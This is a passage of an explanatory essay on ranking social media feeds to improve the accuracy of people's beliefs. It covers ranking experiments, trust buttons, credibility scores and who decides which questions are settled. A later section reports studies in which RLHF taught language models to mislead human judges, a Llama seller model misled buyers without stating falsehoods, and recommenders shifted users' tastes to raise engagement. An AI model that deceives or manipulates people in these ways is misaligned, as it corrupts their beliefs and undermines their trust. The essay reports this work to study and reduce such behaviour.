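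Burton and his colleagues had some evidence for this from an earlier experiment, in which groups of 16 online workers forecast events, such as whether the United States would rejoin the Paris climate agreement by 8 February 2021. Over four rounds, they read their neighbours' forecasts and reasons and could revise their own. In some groups everyone kept the same neighbours, and discussion made the average forecast less accurate. In others, an algorithm with no information about the right answer showed people with middling forecasts the views of people at both extremes, and discussion made the average forecast more accurate.

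### Five feeds compared

In *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) tested intelligence-based ranking on a miniature social network. A 2026 version of the paper received an honourable mention at CHI, a human–computer interaction conference, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users*.

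In the first stage, 497 Americans voted on 72 posts, which the team had paraphrased from real ones. The posts covered six topics, and each topic had six posts for a claim and six against it. People could vote a post up, vote it down or pass. They had a 57% chance of upvoting a post that matched their view and a 24% chance of upvoting one that didn't. Posts that were more toxic got more votes overall.

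In the second stage, 995 other people, half of them liberal, each got one of five feeds. For each topic, they rated their belief from 0 to 100, saw three of the twelve posts, and rated their belief again. The votes from the first stage determined which posts they saw.

| Ranking | The three posts shown |
|---|---|
| Random | Any three |
| Total engagement | Most upvotes and downvotes combined |
| Personalized engagement | Most upvotes from the reader's own political side |
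| Bridging-based | Most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes |
| Intelligence-based | Largest sum of upvotes from the other side and passes from the reader's own side |

The last rule looks for posts that one side values and the other overlooks, which may contain inconvenient facts.

Three topics were matters of value: whether platforms should ever remove content, whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and whether religion has been good for humanity. For the other three, people forecast whether the S&P 500 share index would end July 2023 lower than it had ended January, whether that July would be the hottest on record, and whether President Biden's approval rating would be above 44% at the end of the month. Only the record heat occurred.

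The team measured three changes, where T is 100 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

change in variance = Var(revised beliefs) − Var(initial beliefs)

change in collective error = (T − average revised belief)² − (T − average initial belief)²

change in individual error = average of (revised belief − T)² − average of (initial belief − T)²

A negative change in variance means more consensus, and a negative change in either error means more accuracy. As with the Brier score, the change in individual error on any one forecast includes the change in variance, so people can become more accurate individually just because their estimates move closer together.

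Participants never interacted, so Burton and colleagues studied groups by drawing 10,000 random samples of 100 people from each condition. They then calculated how often a group with one ranking did better than a group with another. A result of 50% would mean no difference.

| Compared with | Bridging did better on consensus about values | Intelligence-based did better on collective accuracy | Intelligence-based did better on individual accuracy |
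|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 35% | 67% | 80% |
| Total engagement | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Personalized engagement | 65% | 60% | 72% |
| Bridging-based | – | 57% | 59% |
| Intelligence-based | 33% | – | – |

Personalized engagement, the ranking most like a commercial feed, did worse on average than every other ranking on all three measures. But its readers rated their posts as more insightful than readers of the other rankings did, and gave them the most upvotes and the fewest downvotes, so a platform that relied on user approval would have chosen this ranking.

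Intelligence-based ranking led to more accurate beliefs than three of the four alternatives, but clearly less accurate beliefs than ranking by total engagement, whose readers found the posts the least civil and the most emotional. Burton says in the University of Copenhagen article that intelligence-based ranking improved accuracy compared with engagement-based ranking, but that is true only when the engagement-based ranking is personalized.

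The paper doesn't explain why ranking by total engagement did so well. It may have been luck, because everyone with that feed saw the same nine posts about the forecasts. In Burton's pilot data, the post with the most votes insulted Biden as "a senile old man" and said any approval of him was baffling, but it pointed towards the right forecast.

Bridging may have done badly because the team's rule used only the ratio of upvotes from the two sides. A post with ten upvotes from each side would rank above one with 150 from one side and 140 from the other. Community Notes requires much more approval than this rule did.

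### How much the experiment can show

Three forecasts are too few to separate good judgement from luck. Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening, and a feed moves its readers' estimate from 50% to 30%. That is an improvement, but if the event happens, their squared error rises from 0.25 to 0.49. Settled questions avoid this problem because their answers are already known, but long-held beliefs about them may be harder to change.

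The sampled groups also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Each condition had about 200 people, so every group of 100 contained half of them. On a single forecast, the average error therefore varies between groups about as much as it would between fresh samples of 200 people. A difference in individual error would have to appear in roughly 97.5% of comparisons to be statistically significant by the usual test. The percentages in the table are averages over three topics, and the effects varied a lot between topics, so some individual differences may be reliable. But an average of 57% or 67% is weak evidence, and Burton and colleagues had set the threshold for supporting their hypotheses at just 51%.

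On a settled question, this version of intelligence-based ranking could lead people away from the truth, because it treats both sides alike. Suppose 80% of people give a true claim a 95% probability and the rest give it 5%. Each side then sees the other's favourite arguments and moves ten points towards it. The average squared error of individual beliefs falls from 0.18 to 0.16, because the doubters' improvement outweighs the others' loss of accuracy. But the average belief drops from 77% to 71%, and four people in five are less accurate than before. A platform that already has the answer would do better to use it in its ranking.

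### Trading engagement for accuracy

A platform could do that without giving up engagement, by subtracting a penalty for misleading people:

score = predicted engagement − w × predicted change in squared error

The weight w determines how much engagement the platform will sacrifice for accuracy. Suppose a user gives a true claim a 60% probability, so the squared error is 0.16. Post A has a 0.30 chance of engagement and would lower the user's belief to 55%, raising the error by 0.0425. Post B has a 0.24 chance of engagement and would raise the belief to 70%, lowering the error by 0.07.

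| Weight on accuracy | Score of post A | Score of post B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.279 | 0.275 |
| 1 | 0.258 | 0.310 |

The scores are equal when 0.06, the difference in engagement, equals 0.1125w. Post B therefore ranks first once the weight exceeds about 0.53.

Squaring the error gives more weight to correcting people who are badly wrong. Moving someone from 5% to 15% confidence in a true claim lowers their squared error by 0.18, while moving someone from 85% to 95% lowers it by only 0.02. A feed with this objective would show explanations mainly to people who reject the answer, provided that the explanations moved any of them, and would show few to people who are already convinced.

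Replacing post A with post B reduces engagement with that slot in the feed by a fifth. If one post in twenty concerns a settled question and every replacement reduces engagement by the same share, total engagement falls by 1%. The loss could be larger if the posts people argue about also bring them back to the feed.

Philipp Lorenz-Spreen, one of the experiment's authors, says in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* that a better algorithm has little value "if users just leave the platform." The evidence from real platforms is fairly encouraging, though it concerns other rankings. The alternative rankings in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge changed time spent by less than a minute a day. In an eight-week experiment on Bluesky around the 2024 election, users had a positive experience with a chronological feed and with one designed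 to vary how extreme the posts were (Northwestern University, 2026). Both feeds had less contentious content than an engagement-ranked one.

A company might still refuse to give up even 1% of its engagement, so Burton's team suggests that regulation may be necessary. In his essay, Burton expects intelligence-based ranking to suit smaller services better, such as the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users are there to be right. Independent firms could also compete to offer ranking software that users add to a large platform.

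### Finding out what readers believe

The formula requires a prediction of how each post will change each reader's belief, but a platform can't observe beliefs the way it observes clicks. It could survey a sample of users inside the feed, as Piccardi and colleagues did. If beliefs about a claim have a standard deviation of 30 points, reliably detecting a one-point difference between two feeds would take about 14,000 people per feed. A large platform could manage a survey of that size.

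Measuring every post this way is impractical, because giving each of the 13,206 vaccine links in Allen, Watts and Rand's study its own comparison group would take more than 370 million answers. A platform could instead test a small sample of posts and predict the effects of the rest, as their study did, then use a large survey to check whether the feed as a whole had the predicted effect.

Some researchers replace the surveys with simulated users. *OpenIIR* (2026), an open simulation platform, gives each user beliefs on 8 to 16 topics and adjusts them after every item the user sees. Its first release includes a run with 200 users over 12 simulated weeks. Simulation is an inexpensive way to catch an obviously bad ranking, but the designers wrote the rule that changes the beliefs, so the results are only as realistic as that rule.

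People differ in how they respond to evidence. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) trains a language model to imitate several kinds of reader, including one who updates correctly, one whose wishes influence the result, and one who gives evidence too much or too little weight. Suppose a post should multiply the odds on a claim by four. A reader who starts at 50% and weighs the evidence correctly ends at 80%, but an underreacting reader might stop at 67% and an overreacting one might go to 89%. A ranking that works for all of these readers is safer than one tuned to a single hypothetical reader.

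Any measure that affects what people see will attract attempts to manipulate it. Suppose 1,000 honest users report that a good post moved them from 60% to 70% on a true claim, which lowers their combined squared error by 70. A saboteur who reports going from 90% to 0% adds 0.99 to the total error, so 71 saboteurs would be enough to make the post look harmful. The platform could make this harder by choosing at random whom to ask and limiting how much each answer counts.

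A different weakness of Burton's vote-based rule is that it ignores downvotes. An organized group of conservatives could therefore upvote a post into liberals' feeds even if most liberals who had seen it downvoted it, and liberals could do the same to conservatives.

### Trust buttons and credible sources

A platform could also reward accuracy through the reactions it offers. People often like a post because it pleases them, whether or not they think it is accurate. Globig, Holtz and colleagues (2023), in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms*, added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated platform in six experiments with 951 people.

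In the first experiment, 106 people reacted to 100 posts from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, half of them true. The share of posts they marked "trust" was 10 percentage points higher for true posts than for false ones, and the share they marked "distrust" was 16 points higher for false posts. The gaps for "like" and "dislike" were only 6 and 3 points. People also used "trust" and "distrust" more often than "like" and "dislike".

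New participants then decided which posts to share and saw how many reactions each one got. They believed the reactions were live, but the numbers came from the first experiment. In one experiment, each person saw a single type of reaction, such as "distrust", and in another they saw both the positive and the negative type. The table shows the percentage of true posts that people shared minus the percentage of false posts they shared, in percentage points.

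| Feedback | One type of reaction | Both types |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or distrust | 18.0 | 10.1 |
| Like or dislike | 8.5 | 4.2 |
| None | 8.4 | 0.8 |

Trust feedback didn't reduce sharing. People shared 36% of posts when they saw both trust and distrust reactions, compared with 30% when they saw both likes and dislikes. A platform might be able to add trust and distrust buttons without losing engagement.

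The effect on belief was smaller and less consistent. At the end, participants rated each post's accuracy from 0 to 100. In the experiment with one type of reaction, their average error was 47.2 points with trust feedback and 50.6 with likes or dislikes. Someone who answered 50 every time would have an average error of 50, so neither group was very good at telling true posts from false ones. Trust feedback made beliefs more accurate in three of the four experiments that measured this.

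Settled questions that divide the parties would be a harder test. For the experiment with both types of reaction, Globig and colleagues selected posts that Democrats and Republicans had trusted to a similar degree. A count of trust reactions shows what an audience already believes, so if most of a community thinks vaccines cause autism, its members will probably distrust a post that says otherwise. Users could also use the button against opponents, as some Community Notes raters seem to do with their ratings.

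Ratings of sources don't depend on the audience's opinion in this way. *Pareto Optimal Re-ranking with Semi-Automated Content Credibility Detection* (2026) calculates the best trade-offs between a feed's original scores and the credibility of its content, ranging from leaving the order alone to sorting purely by credibility. The results depend heavily on how far people scroll. If a user has an 80% chance of going on to each next post, they see five on average and have a 13% chance of reaching the tenth. If the chance is 95%, they see twenty on average and have a 63% chance of reaching the tenth. Moving a credible post from tenth place to first therefore matters much more for people who make short visits.

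A ranking can use a very loose proxy for quality. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of Sill, a service that collects the links a user's contacts on Bluesky or Mastodon have shared and ranks them by how many people shared each one. This might work well for someone whose contacts are careful about what they share.

Even an excellent source rating would miss a misleading headline in a credible newspaper, such as the *Chicago Tribune*'s about the doctor who died after his vaccination. A measure of readers' beliefs could detect the harm, because it captures misleading impressions whether they come from false statements or true ones.

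### Training a language model on its reader's beliefs

The same idea applies to AI answers, because training a chatbot on people's approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) found that this kind of training made wrong answers more convincing. When people judged whether the models' answers were correct, their error rate rose from 42.9% before the training to 58.5% after it on one set of questions, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming tasks.

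Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, rewarded a model for what its reader could correctly predict afterwards. The model writes a paragraph on a subject, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The reward is

log(probability the reader gave to the correct answer)

This reward is a proper scoring rule, so its expected value is highest when the reader's probabilities match the real ones. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question. If it sounds certain and the reader becomes 99% confident in its answer, the expected reward is about −1.85. If it conveys its doubt and the reader is only 60% confident, the expected reward is −0.67. On a settled question, the same rule gives a lower reward for false balance. The reward is −0.69 if the reader is left at 50% on the true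 answer, compared with −0.01 if the reader reaches 99%.

The team first sampled many answers from the model, had another model summarize them with confidence statements based on how often each claim appeared, and taught the original model to write like the summaries. The team then trained it with the reward, using a simulated reader and questions from an existing collection. The resulting version of Llama 2 7B was about as accurate as models trained for factuality, but its readers' probabilities were considerably better calibrated, whether the readers were people or software. The improvement carried over to scientific and biomedical questions the model hadn't been trained on.

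Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, applied a similar idea to whole conversations. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

(listener's distance from the truth afterwards − distance beforehand) / number of messages from the speaker

Belief misalignment is the sum of the listener's errors over all the relevant facts. It can detect deception that involves no false statements. For example, if a house has no garage, but the seller's praise of the driveway raises the buyer's estimate of the chance that it has one from 50% to 80%, the buyer is further from the truth. In 60 conversations that people rated for deception, belief misalignment had a correlation of 0.79 with their ratings, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements.

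The team then trained a small Llama model to play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house.

| Model | Belief misalignment | Success at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction-trained version | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered conversations | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| Trained with belief misalignment as a penalty | 0.11 | 0.40 |

The penalty cut misalignment by 77.6%, but success also fell by about a quarter. Scores varied widely between conversations, and Abdulhai and colleagues say the penalty did not significantly reduce performance. Fine-tuning on filtered conversations removed about half the misalignment with almost no loss of performance. Asking a model to be honest was unreliable, since a larger Llama model told to be truthful scored 0.75.

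The listener in these conversations was another language model, and so was the judge of the listener's beliefs. A model trained against one simulated listener may learn that listener's quirks rather than how to inform people. Band and colleagues' tests with human readers ease this concern, but they didn't cover people who strongly doubt a settled answer.

### An incentive to manipulate

A system that is rewarded for changing beliefs may learn to use whatever changes them. The same change in a reader's belief reduces squared error by the same amount, whether the reader understood a good study or was frightened by a photograph of a sick child.

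*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) studied a closely related problem with simulated users whose tastes changed in response to their feed. Some tastes made users more predictable and so easier to engage. A recommender that maximized long-term engagement learned to push users towards those tastes. It scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a recommender that considered only the next choice.

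To discourage this, Carroll and colleagues changed the objective to

engagement + a × (engagement judged by the user's initial tastes) + b × (engagement judged by the tastes the user would have developed with a random feed)

The added terms lower the score of a system that succeeds only by changing what people want. When all three terms had equal weight, the long-term recommender kept users much closer to their original tastes, and its engagement score fell 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28.

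Penalizing every change in belief would defeat the objective on a settled question that many people get wrong, because the purpose is to change their initial belief. A platform could instead penalize changes in beliefs that it has no reason to influence. For example, if people accepted the evidence on vaccines more readily once they liked a particular party, a system might learn to shift their politics first. A penalty on political change would discourage this.

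Scoring each post only by its immediate effect might also help, because the system would not be rewarded for planning a series of posts to influence people. In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender that considered only the next choice still shifted people's tastes, but much less than one that planned further ahead.

Burton answers the charge of manipulation by arguing that every feed influences people. Even a chronological feed favours whoever posts most often. He would publish how the ranking works and let users decide whether to use it. The ranking could still work if users knew about it, since an AI succeeded in talking people out of a conspiracy theory even when Costello and colleagues had told them it would try. But if a method works only while users don't know about it, that is a good reason not to use it.

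### Who decides what is settled

All of this assumes the platform has the right answer. If the claim in the earlier example were false, post B would raise the reader's squared error by 0.13, and the formula would still promote it.

Deferring to an official body is one way to choose the answer, but a change to the website of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) shows the danger. For years the site said that research had found no link between vaccines and autism. HealthDay (2025) reported that on 19 November 2025 the CDC changed the page to call the statement that vaccines don't cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that studies hadn't ruled out that infant vaccines do. The page also claimed that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. Good Morning America reports that the new wording reflected earlier claims by the health secretary,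 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. His department said the update reflected "gold standard, evidence-based science."

Medical and patient groups objected the next day. In the AAFP's *Statement from Leading Medical, Health and Patient Advocacy Groups* (2025), they cited more than 25 years of research around the world that had consistently concluded that vaccines are not linked to autism. The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims* describes researchers who no longer trusted the agency's website.

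The groups are right about the evidence. No study can rule out an effect too small for it to detect, so under the CDC's new standard, almost no finding that something is harmless would count as settled. The change is a clear example of an official source making a settled question look open.

The effect on a ranking would have been immediate. A platform doesn't have to treat a claim as simply true or false, and can give it a probability q instead. When a reader moves from belief p to belief r, the expected change in squared error is

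r² − p² − 2q(r − p)

If q is close to 1, this gives nearly the same results as before, and post B ranks first when the weight is 1. Suppose a platform took q from the CDC and lowered it to 0.5 when the CDC's page changed. Moving a reader from 60% to 70% would count as a small harm, and moving them from 60% to 55% as a small benefit. Post A, which makes people less sure of the truth, would immediately rank first.

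People made the opposite mistake about the origin of COVID-19, treating an open question as closed. In a February 2020 statement in *The Lancet*, 27 scientists condemned suggestions of a non-natural origin as conspiracy theories. One of the statement's organizers ran a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In February 2021, Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made, an idea that public debate often confused with a laboratory accident involving a natural virus. Facebook dropped the rule that May, the same month 18 scientists wrote in *Science* that natural and laboratory origins both remained viable. The question was still open in January 2025, when the CIA said with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely.

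A belief-based ranking could have made that mistake worse, because it would have tried to change what readers believed instead of just removing posts. Suppose a fair reading of the evidence gave a laboratory origin a 40% chance, and a reader believed exactly that. A platform certain that the idea was false would count moving the reader to 10% as an improvement of 0.15, but the expected result is a loss of 0.09. With q set at 0.4, the formula would have favored leaving the reader's belief unchanged.

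A platform could treat a question as settled only when there is a large body of direct evidence and mutually independent expert bodies in several countries agree. An agency's current position or a confident statement by a group of scientists is not enough. The finding that vaccines don't cause autism would have met this standard both before and after the CDC changed its page. A natural origin for COVID-19 would not have met it in 2020, because there was little direct evidence either way. The platform could publish its list of settled questions with the reasons for each, so that outsiders could challenge an entry. A strict list would leave out most breaking news, including rumours that do damage within hours.

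A platform needs no such ruling to find out what its users think, because it can ask them, and it could then reward posts that give people an accurate picture of one another. In four studies with 7,295 people, *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found that engagement ranking over-represented moral and emotional political posts that favoured the reader's own side, which distorted people's view of the group's norms. Surveying scientists and rewarding posts that match the results could also correct mistaken ideas about how many of them accept a claim, although someone would still have to decide who counts as a scientist in the field. This would probably change beliefs about the claim itself only a little, as the climate consensus message did in its 27-country test.
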